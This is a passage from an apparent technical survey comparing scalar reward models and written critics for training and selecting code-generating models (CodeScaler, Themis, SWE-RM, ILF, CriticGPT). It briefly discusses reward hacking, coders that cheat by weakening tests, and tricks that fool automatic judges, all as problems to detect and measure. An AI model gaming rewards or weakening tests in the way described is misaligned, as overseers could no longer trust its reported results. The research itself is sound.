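| Valid | 4 | +1.57 | 4.02 | +1.73 |
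| Valid | −1 | −0.39 | 0.31 | −0.46 |
| Valid | −3 | −1.18 | 0.05 | −0.62 |
| Invalid | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.65 |

The invalid response ranks above two real programs by raw score, but narrowly last by mapped score. The mapping barely changes high scores and moves low ones closer together. Negative scores were common enough to matter at the start of training, when 32.2% of the coder's programs had one. By step 200, the share had fallen to 2.1%.

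### Results in training

Zhu and colleagues trained two base models on the DeepCoder problems, using each reward separately. The figures below estimate pass@1, in per cent, from eight programs per problem, and are averaged over LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and problems from the contest site Codeforces.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
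| SkyworkRM | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Execution reward (pass/fail) | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

CodeScaler is the only learned score in the table that gives better results than training on test results. Its margin for the 8B model is 1.55 points, mostly from Codeforces (16.43 to 19.61) and none from MBPP. The table doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so a margin of that size could be partly luck. The 14B margin of 4.23 points is more convincing, although the baseline looks weak on MBPP, where the 14B model trained on test results scored 75.45, below the 8B model's 76.01. Without MBPP, CodeScaler's lead at 14B would still be about 3.6 points.

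The researchers credit the graded score, which gives the coder something to learn from even when all eight programs pass or all eight fail, although the pairs did not teach CodeScaler to rank failures. The experiment does not rule out other explanations. CodeScaler inherits what SkyworkRM learned from its own preference data. It also distils an earlier 250-step run on the same problems and tests, so the coder trained on its scores benefits from computation that the pass/fail coder did not have. A longer pass/fail run would have been a useful control.

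CodeScaler also scored higher on two synthetic collections, by 0.64 to 2.18 points. Weak tests are a likely reason for the gap. One synthetic problem allows inputs up to 30, but its tests stop at 9, so a program whose running time grows exponentially passes them all.

In a further experiment, the researchers added 20,000 problems written by GPT-4o, without tests, to the 24,000 from DeepCoder and trained the 8B model using only CodeScaler's scores. The model reached 39.60, 14.64 points above the base model, with the extra 20,000 problems contributing about one point of that gain. This run needed no tests, but training CodeScaler did, because its training pairs came from DeepCoder's tests.

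The other reward models did badly on the larger set. Training with SkyworkRM collapsed, with responses growing extremely long and the reward falling quickly. This differs from the usual reward hacking, in which the reward rises. SkyworkRM's reported score of 30.98 comes from the best checkpoint before the collapse. Training with AceCodeRM did not collapse, but the coder got steadily worse, and the reported score was 32.43.

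To look for reward hacking in CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues extended the 8B run from 250 to 650 steps, and the reward and pass@1 both kept rising. They also retained the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which some recent methods drop, because it made training on learned scores more stable.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

SkyworkRM's 29.33 in the table comes from training without the syntax check or the mapping. Adding both raised the score to about 32.0, and replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler while keeping both raised it to 38.56. CodeScaler is a copy of SkyworkRM fine-tuned on code pairs, so about 6.6 points come from that additional training.

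A reward model can compensate for gaps in the tests it later replaces, but it also depends on the quality of the tests behind its training pairs. The researchers built a second version of CodeScaler from a run on KodCode, whose tests are synthetic, and used both versions to train coding models on a different synthetic collection, rStarCoder. The models trained with the KodCode version scored lower on all three reported benchmarks, with 11.58 against 15.95 on Codeforces. On CodeContests and Codeforces, they also scored lower than models trained with rStarCoder's own pass/fail tests.

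Zhu and colleagues also tried a looser rule, closer to AceCodeRM's, that counted a program as good if it passed more than 70% of its tests. The average score fell from 38.56 to 37.94, and they conclude that the strict rule is better. But the looser rule scored higher on CodeContests (35.04 against 33.94) and Codeforces (21.44 against 19.61), so partial credit may have helped on hard contest problems. Nearly all of its deficit came from MBPP, where it scored almost five points lower.

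### Choosing among finished programs

On programs that Qwen3-8B-Base generated while training on DeepCoder, CodeScaler scored a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, and the top-scoring program in a group was correct 79.8% of the time. CodeScaler's training pairs came from the same model and problems, so these figures may overstate its accuracy on other programs. Both figures measure discrimination rather than calibration, though the researchers call the scores well calibrated. Calibration would require a predicted probability that a program passes, which a Bradley-Terry score does not provide.

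The reward model's mistakes are related to code length. Among the programs that scored highest in their group, incorrect ones were on average 28% longer than correct ones. Among those that scored lowest, correct ones were about half as long as incorrect ones. In one example, the task is to count the swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all the black ones to the right. A short correct program scored 3.97, while a longer one that moved the black balls to the left scored 7.53. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the wrong program a 97% probability of being the better one.

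The researchers describe CodeScaler's best-of-8 performance as comparable to that of CURE, the method that writes its own unit tests. On LiveCodeBench, CURE scored 43.63 and SkyworkRM 37.7, while CodeScaler scored 41.29 in an ablation table. CodeScaler's average over the four benchmarks is 42.88 in one table and 44.15 in another, so small differences deserve little weight. CodeScaler has a clearer advantage in speed. It is ten times faster because for each problem it makes eight passes through a network, while CURE has to write eight tests and then run 64 checks.

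Skill at selection turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness in training:

| Reward model | Best-of-8 average | Coder trained on its scores |
|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.15 | 38.56 |

SkyworkRM is better than the 4B CodeScaler at picking finished programs, yet the coder trained on its scores is almost eight points worse. The missing safeguards explain some of this. Another likely reason is that training keeps changing the coder in whatever way raises the score, while selection uses the reward model only once, on programs from a coder that wasn't trained on its scores.

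### What counts as a fair scalar baseline

With the same coder, problems and training algorithm, replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler as the scalar reward model raised the 8B result from 29.33 to 38.56, from well below the execution reward's result to slightly above it. A textual critic that beat SkyworkRM by five points in this setting would still trail CodeScaler by about four, so its win over SkyworkRM would be little evidence that textual critiques work better than scalar rewards.

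Earlier results were similar. When Zeng and colleagues used reward models to choose among 16 programs from Llama-3.1-8B, two older general-purpose Skywork models scored 41.1 and 42.5, barely above Llama's 40.9 without selection. AceCodeRM scored 47.7. A version of AceCodeRM built on Llama instead of Qwen's coding model scored only 41.6, so the choice of base model can remove most of the benefit.

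A fair comparison between a scalar reward model and a textual critic would therefore start both from the same network, train them on the same programs and test results, and give them the same protection against invalid code. Cao and He come closer to this by replacing their own critic with a scalar model. Zhu and colleagues compare CodeScaler only with test-based methods and other scalar reward models, and include no textual critic in their main tables or appendices.

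## Themis and SWE-RM: scoring several qualities of code and whole repositories

CodeScaler and AceCodeRM score short Python programs for correctness alone. Real software projects also need code that is fast, readable and secure, and one change may touch several files. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained scalar reward models to score such qualities separately. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar reward model to score an AI agent's whole attempt at fixing an issue in a repository.

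### Five criteria and eight languages

The Themis benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs, each with a task and a label showing which program is better. Each pair is judged on one of five criteria: functional correctness, execution efficiency (speed), memory efficiency, readability and maintainability, or security. The programs are in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. A reward model scores the two programs separately, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better one gets the higher score, compared with 50% for guessing.

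Many pairs come from commits, the recorded changes to projects on GitHub. The researchers kept commits that changed one file, ended up in the project, and were judged by several language models to have a single purpose. They treated the new version as the better one and used a language model to write a task that either version could answer. Other pairs come from existing datasets, some with measured running times.

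Paul and colleagues tested existing reward models for code, mathematics and general use (more than 50 by the abstract's count, 45 by the introduction's) against their own, which have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A selection, with accuracy in per cent:

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |
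| Themis, 8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis, 0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Athene-RM, 70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 |

Athene-RM, a general-purpose model, had the best average of the existing reward models. AceCodeRM was little better than guessing on speed and security, which its training never covered. CodeScaler's extra training on correctness left it slightly worse than SkyworkRM, its starting point, on speed, readability and security.

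That training also barely improved accuracy on correctness here, although it had made the scores much more useful for training a code-generating model. The improvement was clearer on pairs of Python programs altered with tricks known to fool automatic judges, where CodeScaler's accuracy was 75.4% and SkyworkRM's was 57.7%.

The Themis models had an advantage on this benchmark because much of their training data came from the same kinds of source. Paul and colleagues kept the repositories and dates of the commits separate, so the two sets overlap in style but not in content. The advantage shows in the correctness results, where the 8B Themis leads CodeScaler by 13 points on commits and by 4 on a set of contest repairs whose training portion it had learned from. CodeScaler is ahead by less than a point on three other sets of buggy and fixed programs. The memory results rest on only 289 pairs.

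Text-producing judges did badly. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a *generative reward model* as one that writes a judgement in words and derives a score from it. The R3 models, which have 4 to 14 billion parameters and reason before they score, averaged between 41% and 45%, below the 50% expected by chance. Paul and colleagues attribute this to how coarse text scores are. A judge that rates both programs 4 out of 5 has not ranked them, and the below-chance averages suggest that such ties counted as errors. A 32B generative model from Nvidia averaged 71.7%, compared with 80.0% for SkyworkRM.

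None of these judges was trained on the Themis pairs, so the gap between them and Themis is weak evidence about how textual critiques compare with scalar rewards. SkyworkRM wasn't trained on those pairs either, so its lead over the judges is more informative. The result concerns only the scores, because Paul and colleagues did not test whether a coder could have used the judges' explanations.

### Telling one model which quality to score

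The Themis models are Qwen3 models trained further in two stages, first on about 110,000 general preference pairs and then on more than 350,000 pairs of code. About 127,000 of the code pairs come from commits. Another 55,000 match a good answer with a copy to which a language model added bugs. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus two smaller terms. One trains the model to predict the text of the preferred program, and the other is meant to keep scores centred near zero.

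One network scores programs on all five criteria. It takes an instruction, the task and the program as input. The instruction names a criterion, gives examples of good practice, and directs the model to give higher scores to programs that better meet the criterion. For memory, the examples include using efficient data structures and avoiding leaks. To get a security score for the same program, a user changes the instruction and runs the network again.

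During training, 65% of the pairs came with an instruction that named their own criterion, 20% with one that listed all five, and 15% with none. This mixture lets the model work with or without a named criterion.

Naming the criterion in the instruction helped less than training on pairs that covered more than correctness. The 8B model averaged 89.8% when the instruction named the criterion being tested and 88.2% when it listed all of them. A version trained without instructions reached 87.9%. A version trained only on correctness pairs averaged 78.6% and scored 58.8% on speed. Training five specialist models and merging their weights gave only 77.1%, probably because their scores were on different scales.

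Variety in the programming languages used for training also mattered. When trained on 50,000 pairs in Python alone, the 8B model scored 86% on Python and about 70% on C++. With the same number of pairs spread over all eight languages, it scored 85% on Python and 84% on C++.

### When correctness and speed disagree

Suppose the task is to decide whether two different entries in a list of numbers add up to a target. These two programs attempt it:

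```python
# correct but slow
def has_pair(nums, target):
    return any(nums[i] + nums[j] == target
               for i in range(len(nums)) for j in range(i))

# fast but wrong
def has_pair(nums, target):
    seen = set(nums)
    return any(target - n in seen for n in nums)
```

On a list of 100,000 numbers with no matching pair, the slow program checks about five billion pairs and the fast one does 100,000 lookups. But the fast program can use one entry twice. For the list [1, 3] and the target 6, it returns True because 3 + 3 = 6.

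Suppose a reward model gives a slow, correct program 3 for correctness and 0 for speed, and a fast, incorrect one 1 and 4. With equal weights, the averages are 1.5 and 2.5, so best-of-N would submit the incorrect program. The correct one scores higher only if correctness has more than two thirds of the weight. The training pairs don't determine that weight, because each pair was labelled on one criterion. A developer can avoid the problem by using speed only to choose among programs that already pass their tests.

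This conflict is rare in the Themis benchmark because the researchers removed commits with mixed purposes. If a commit makes a program faster without affecting the other qualities, a model that doesn't distinguish between the five qualities can still rank the two versions correctly. That may be why the model without instructions came within two points of the full model.

Separate scores keep information that an average of several qualities loses, but they still cannot distinguish between two unrelated correctness bugs, such as those in the digit-counting programs A and B. A user could in principle instruct the model to score a single requirement, such as whether any digit is reused, but Paul and colleagues trained and tested it only on the five broad criteria.

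The Themis paper also did not train a coder on the model's scores. Instead, it had reward models rank 40 solutions to each contest problem, a task it describes as a good predictor of usefulness in training. The 8B Themis and CodeScaler did about equally well. SWE-RM gives reason to doubt that ranking ability alone is enough to predict that usefulness.

### How SWE-RM scores an agent's attempt

A coding agent is a language model that works on a repository in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code until it submits a patch. The record of those steps is its *trajectory*. SWE-RM reads the issue, the full trajectory and the patch, and then predicts one token, YES if the agent resolved the issue and NO if it did not. The score comes from the probabilities of the two tokens:

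```
score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))
```

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, it estimates the probability that an attempt succeeds, so researchers can check it against how often attempts with similar scores succeed.

SWE-RM runs no code, but it can benefit from the results of code that the agent ran. The trajectory includes the output of every command, so if the agent wrote a test and it failed, the failure is in SWE-RM's input.

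Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 trajectories from two Qwen coding models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and about 100,000 were usable. They labelled each one by running the tests that fail before the official fix and pass after it. Like CodeScaler, SWE-RM therefore needs tests for its training data but not for scoring. It has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token.

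### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Early in the project, Shum and colleagues had two scorers that looked about equally good at choosing the best of several attempts. Scorer A raised the share of resolved issues by 4.7 points and scorer B by 4.5. When the team used the scores as rewards, the coder trained with A improved steadily, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Selection uses only the top score in a group, while reinforcement learning uses all of them. Take four attempts at one issue, two correct and two wrong, with invented scores:

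| Attempt | Scorer A | Advantage | Scorer B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +0.93 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.2 | −1.67 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.7 | +0.19 |

Both scorers select a correct attempt. In training, scorer B makes both wrong attempts more likely, and its largest update makes a correct attempt less likely.

The researchers measured discrimination with AUC (another name for AUROC) and calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its ECE was about a third of B's. ECE sorts the attempts into ten bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of attempts that succeeded, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin. If attempts that score about 0.9 succeed 60% of the time, that bin's gap is 0.3.

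Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward model for training needs good discrimination and good calibration. Their argument for discrimination is convincing, as the table shows. Their argument for calibration is weaker, because it relies on the claim that training on a perfectly calibrated score gives, on average, the same update as training on the true outcomes. If a coding model resolves half its issues, a scorer that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give the model no signal to learn from.

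Poor calibration can also be harmless. Halving all of A's scores in the table would ruin its calibration but leave every advantage unchanged, since advantages are relative to the group. Shum and colleagues trained with GSPO, which computes advantages the same way as GRPO. Calibration matters more when developers add the score to another reward, because the score's scale then affects how much it counts in the total.

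The experiment cannot show whether discrimination or calibration made the difference, because both changed between scorers A and B, and so did the training data. Each scorer learned from 20,000 trajectories. A's came from several coders and several collections of issues, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from Claude alone and a single collection, with four failures for every success.

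### Gains in selection and training

The finished SWE-RM chose among 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table compares it with the earlier scorers from the SWE-Gym and DeepSWE projects. The first two columns describe the scores on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash. The others give the percentage of issues resolved by the selected attempts, for Flash and for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

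| Scorer | AUC | Calibration error | Flash, best of 32 | Max, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | – | – | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0 | 74.6 |

Selection with generated tests did no better than 54.6% and 67.6%. SWE-RM's gains of 10.4 and 7.6 points are large, but its AUC is barely above SWE-Gym's. This may be because the researchers computed AUC over attempts at all 500 tasks together. A scorer can get a high AUC by recognising easy tasks, but that doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same task, and it doesn't help training that compares attempts within a group.

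The gains also come from how much text SWE-RM can read. With SWE-Gym's limit of 32,000 tokens, a version of SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of Max's trajectories, and selection gave 67.4%. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, it could score 99.5% of them, and selection gave 73.0%. Much of SWE-RM's lead over earlier scorers may therefore come from being able to read whole trajectories.

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score s to the test result:

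```
reward = 1 + s      if the tests pass
         s          if they fail
         s − 0.5    if the agent did not finish
```

Because s lies between 0 and 1, an attempt that fails the tests can never receive a higher reward than one that passes. The score ranks the attempts within each of these two groups.

A 30B coder trained on this combined reward resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in single attempts, against 51.8% with tests alone. That is a difference of 15 tasks, from one reported run of each. With SWE-RM's score alone, the coder improved faster at first but levelled off lower than with the combined reward. The same coders also took four other benchmarks:

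| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward scored highest on all four, 1.5 to 2.5 points above tests alone, which makes luck a less likely explanation. A scalar score can therefore add something useful to a pass/fail reward without any written feedback. The poorly calibrated scorer was a third early model, trained on only 5,000 trajectories. It also had a lower AUC, so its failure can't be attributed to calibration alone either.

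### What the training data changed

The amount of training data affected calibration more than selection. Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could get worse at selection as the number of candidates grew, since each new candidate is another chance for a wrong attempt to get a very high score. Selection improved up to about 25,000 trajectories and then changed little. Calibration error kept falling, from 0.481 with 500 trajectories to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

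The balance of successes and failures in the training data had a similar effect. With two successes per failure, the calibration error on Flash's attempts was 0.080 and selection gave 62.0%. With eight failures per success, the error rose to 0.349, but selection gave 60.2%. This would be expected if the scorer learns how common success is. Flash resolves about half its issues, so a scorer trained mostly on failures would score its attempts too low but might still rank them sensibly.

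Mixing trajectories from different coders reduced the calibration error on Flash's attempts to 0.033, from 0.148 with Flash's own trajectories and 0.113 with Claude's. On Max's attempts, Max's own trajectories gave better calibration and slightly better selection than the mixture. Among the issue collections, SWE-rebench gave the best AUC for both coders, but SWE-smith gave better calibration. The final model used mostly SWE-rebench data, with some from the other collections.

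### How far to trust SWE-bench Verified

SWE-RM's selection results all come from SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

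Faulty tests distort the evaluation of scorers as well as coders. If SWE-RM gives a high score to a correct patch that a bad test rejects, the test's error lowers SWE-RM's measured performance in selection, AUC and calibration. Comparisons between scorers are less distorted than the absolute figures, because every scorer was evaluated on the same tasks. In the reinforcement-learning comparison, the models trained with each reward probably both failed many of the faulty tasks, so those tasks did not affect the 15-task difference.

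Training exposure is harder to correct for. A scorer whose base model had seen the official fix might recognise a matching patch without being able to judge an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's finding does not show that this happened with SWE-RM. The results on SWE-bench Live, which uses more recent issues, are some evidence that exposure does not explain the gain from using SWE-RM in training, but there is no similar check on its use for selection.

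### Written criteria against a bare score

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, compared a single score with a written checklist, or rubric. For each issue, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository and wrote criteria for a good patch, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The criteria covered the scope of the edits, the requirements in the issue, the code's behaviour when run, and signs of cheating such as weakened tests. GPT-5 then marked each criterion as met or not, and the patch's score was the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight. A patch that meets criteria with weights of 2 and 1 but misses one with a weight of 3 scores 3/6, or 0.5.

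GPT-5 also produced the bare score, a number between 0 and 1, after reading the issue and the patch. On SWE-bench Verified, with 16 patches to choose from for each issue, the patches chosen with the rubric resolved 40.6% of issues for one coder and 54.2% for another, compared with 37.1% and 50.2% for those chosen with the bare score.

The rubric had an advantage unrelated to its form, because the agent that wrote it had explored the repository and the bare scorer had not. In another test, the same agent explored the repository and wrote a reference patch, and GPT-5 scored candidates by their similarity to it. This gave 35.0% and 49.6%, below the bare score, so access to the repository was not enough by itself. The test does not show how a bare scorer would do with the same access, and the bare scorer was not a trained reward model like SWE-RM.

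Because the criteria are written down, a reader can check why a patch scored low. Raghavendra and colleagues took patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7, and had GPT-5 classify the criteria those patches failed. It judged 54% of the failures useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% included redundant criteria and criteria that required one particular fix when another would work. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so the 54% figure may be too high.

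Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a model to write an analysis of a trajectory before giving a YES or NO verdict. They started from a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model family behind SWE-RM. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 example analyses by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same issue. Reinforcement learning on the remaining trajectories then rewarded the model for verdicts that matched the test results.

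Accuracy on 43,445 held-out trajectories rose from 57% to 66% after training on the examples, and to 78% after reinforcement learning. About 66% of those trajectories were successful, so a model that always answered YES would also have scored 66%. The final model identifies 64% of the failures, while the original model identified almost none. On trajectories from R2E-Gym, one of the three sources, the final model's accuracy is only 62%, lower than the 68% it would get by always answering YES.

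Training the model to write its analysis was also slow. The reinforcement learning took 533 hours on 128 Huawei processors, while training SWE-RM took about 20 hours on four machines with Nvidia H100s. Hu and Chong leave for future work a comparison with scalar scorers and tests of whether the analyses are grounded in evidence and help to repair a failed attempt.

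## ILF and CriticGPT: critiques written by people and critiques written for them

Later work has been testing two claims about written feedback on code. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) claimed that feedback written by people can train a code-generation model better than examples of correct programs can. In June 2024, OpenAI claimed that its model CriticGPT wrote better critiques of code than its paid human reviewers did.

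### ILF: training a coder on repaired programs

Chen and colleagues call their method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). In one of their examples, the task is to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, and the faulty program adds up the three lowest numbers of any sign:

```python
lst.sort()
return sum(lst[:3])
```

The written feedback points out the difference and tells the coder to ignore zero and negative numbers. The repaired program adds one line that removes them before sorting.

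The full procedure has five steps:

1. The coder, a 6.1-billion-parameter model called CodeGen-Mono, writes 30 programs for each of MBPP's 974 tasks. On 321 tasks, none of the 30 passes.
2. For these tasks, paid annotators choose a failing program that looks easy to fix, explain what is wrong, and repair it with as few edits as possible. After checking the feedback by hand and the repairs with tests, Chen and colleagues kept 195 sets of program, feedback and repair.
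3. A second copy of CodeGen-Mono, the refiner, learns from 44 tasks to turn a failing program and its feedback into the annotator's repair.
4. The refiner receives failing programs and feedback for 128 other tasks, without the repairs. At least one of its 30 attempts passes on 61% of them.
5. The coder trains on one passing program for each of those tasks, 78 in all. It sees the task and the program but never the feedback.

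The paper's theory gives the test result R a central place. It defines an ideal coder that writes program x for task t with a probability proportional to

```
exp(β · R(x, t))
```

where R is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, and β sets how strongly the ideal coder prefers passing programs. Training moves the real coder towards this ideal, which requires examples of passing programs. On the chosen tasks, the coder's own samples contain none, so pass/fail rewards alone would teach it nothing. Written feedback helps the refiner find passing programs, and the tests then determine which ones the coder trains on.

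### How much the feedback contributed

Chen and colleagues tested the trained coder on 100 other MBPP tasks. Every trained version in the table started from CodeGen-Mono, and the figures are percentages:

| Programs used for training | Feedback from | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26 | 59 |
| MBPP's reference solutions | – | 22 | 63 |
| Annotators' own repairs | – | 33 | 68 |
| Refiner's repairs (ILF) | Annotators | 36 | 68 |
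| InstructGPT's repairs, one example in its prompt | InstructGPT | 19 | 55 |
| InstructGPT's repairs, two examples | InstructGPT | 25 | 59 |

ILF raised pass@1 by 10 points, while training directly on the annotators' repairs raised it by 7. The 3-point difference is small on a test of 100 tasks, and both methods had the same pass@10. The refiner had also learned from 44 human repairs, so ILF did not depend on feedback alone. ILF's practical appeal is that explaining a fault may take less work than fixing it. The experiment did not test this because the annotators did both, which took an average of 27 minutes and cost $23 per program.

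Training on MBPP's reference solutions worked less well than training on either kind of repair. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reference solutions differ too much from what CodeGen-Mono would write, and found that more of them had very low probability under the model. A repaired program stays close to the model's own attempt, which may explain much of the advantage of training on repairs, whether or not they came from written feedback.

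There is better evidence that the content of the feedback affects the model's repairs. Before any fine-tuning, CodeGen-Mono repaired 13.8% of the failing programs within ten attempts when given feedback on the program it was repairing, and 4.0% when given feedback on a different program.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote shorter and worse feedback than the annotators. In a sample of 50 comments from each source, the annotators' comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. Although every program was wrong, 14% of InstructGPT's comments identified nothing to fix, and another 8% were unrelated to the code. But the table does not isolate the effect of feedback quality, because InstructGPT also wrote the repairs. Only repairs that passed the tests were used for training, so bad feedback cannot by itself explain why the coder performed worse after training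 than before. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow as models improved.

ILF's baselines did not include a scalar reward model or reinforcement learning on test results. Its experiments compare written feedback with no feedback and with ready-made programs, so they do not measure how written feedback compares with a score.

### CriticGPT: known bugs and rated critiques

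CriticGPT, by contrast, was meant to write critiques for human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the model then trains on the reward model's scores. If the raters overlook a bug, the reward model may learn to favour buggy code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that would help raters find such bugs.

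The researchers needed programs with known bugs, and used two kinds. For *inserted bugs*, contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle fault, then described it as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the fault in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. *Detected bugs* occurred naturally in ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. Inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find, while detected bugs were closer to the mistakes models really make.

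Contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained a trivial complaint or fake problem, and how good it was overall. Knowing the bug in advance made the contractors agree more often. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because the less consistent ratings produced a weaker reward model.

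### The reward model behind the critic

CriticGPT was trained with a scalar reward model. The reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings of critiques, and PPO then trained the critic to write critiques with high scores. The project therefore still relied on a score, but applied it to the critique instead of the program. Later critics, such as those from SCOPE and from Xie and colleagues, needed no human ratings because they were rewarded when their advice led to a working program.

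In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) also use numerical rewards to train a model that writes review comments. One reward measures how close a comment is in meaning to a human reviewer's. The other measures how well a second model reproduces the developers' edits after reading the comment.

The reward model had a second job in CriticGPT, which was to control the length of critiques. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues managed this trade-off with a search at the time of writing. The search forces the critic to quote another piece of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it returns the one with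 the highest value of

```
reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages
```

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search returns the short critique. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it returns the long one. Users can therefore choose between thoroughness and fewer false alarms without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data, because testing that would have required a separate RLHF run for each setting.

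### Results for critics, people and teams

On detected bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The paper's interval of 60.5% to 65.1% is only a 69% confidence interval, and a 95% interval would be roughly 58% to 67%. On inserted bugs, which resembled most of the training data, contractors preferred model critiques over 80% of the time.

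Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, though the paper shows the detection rates only in charts. McAleese and colleagues roughly extrapolate that, without the special training, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique. The paper attributes the reviewers' lower detection rate mainly to shorter reviews, followed by unfamiliar libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

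In the human-model teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. Teams wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone and made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though more than people alone. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones in 60.4% of comparisons, about the same rate as for CriticGPT by itself. The benefit of adding a person to CriticGPT was therefore fewer false alarms at a similar level of thoroughness.

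Better critiques do not necessarily lead to better judgements. In a separate experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult contest problem, one correct and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers never trained a code-generating model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, so its effect on generated code is unknown.

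A side experiment came closest to comparing text with a score. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate the probability that a program was free of inserted bugs. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A written critique can therefore identify faults that a scalar model misses. But the researchers chose these cases because the classifier failed on them, and a critic asked to list problems can catch a bug without being able to tell good programs from bad ones.

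### When the bug does not exist

Take the correct program for counting three-digit even numbers, which collects permutations of the digits in a set. A critic might claim that it counts 202 twice for the list [0, 2, 2] because the list contains two 2s. The claim sounds reasonable, since `permutations` does produce 202 twice, but the set keeps only one copy. A coder that believes the critique might remove the repeated digits first:

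```python
len({p for p in permutations(set(digits), 3) if p[0] != 0 and p[2] % 2 == 0})
```

For [0, 2, 2], only the digits 0 and 2 are left, too few to form a three-digit permutation. The program now returns 0 instead of 2, so applying the critique broke it.
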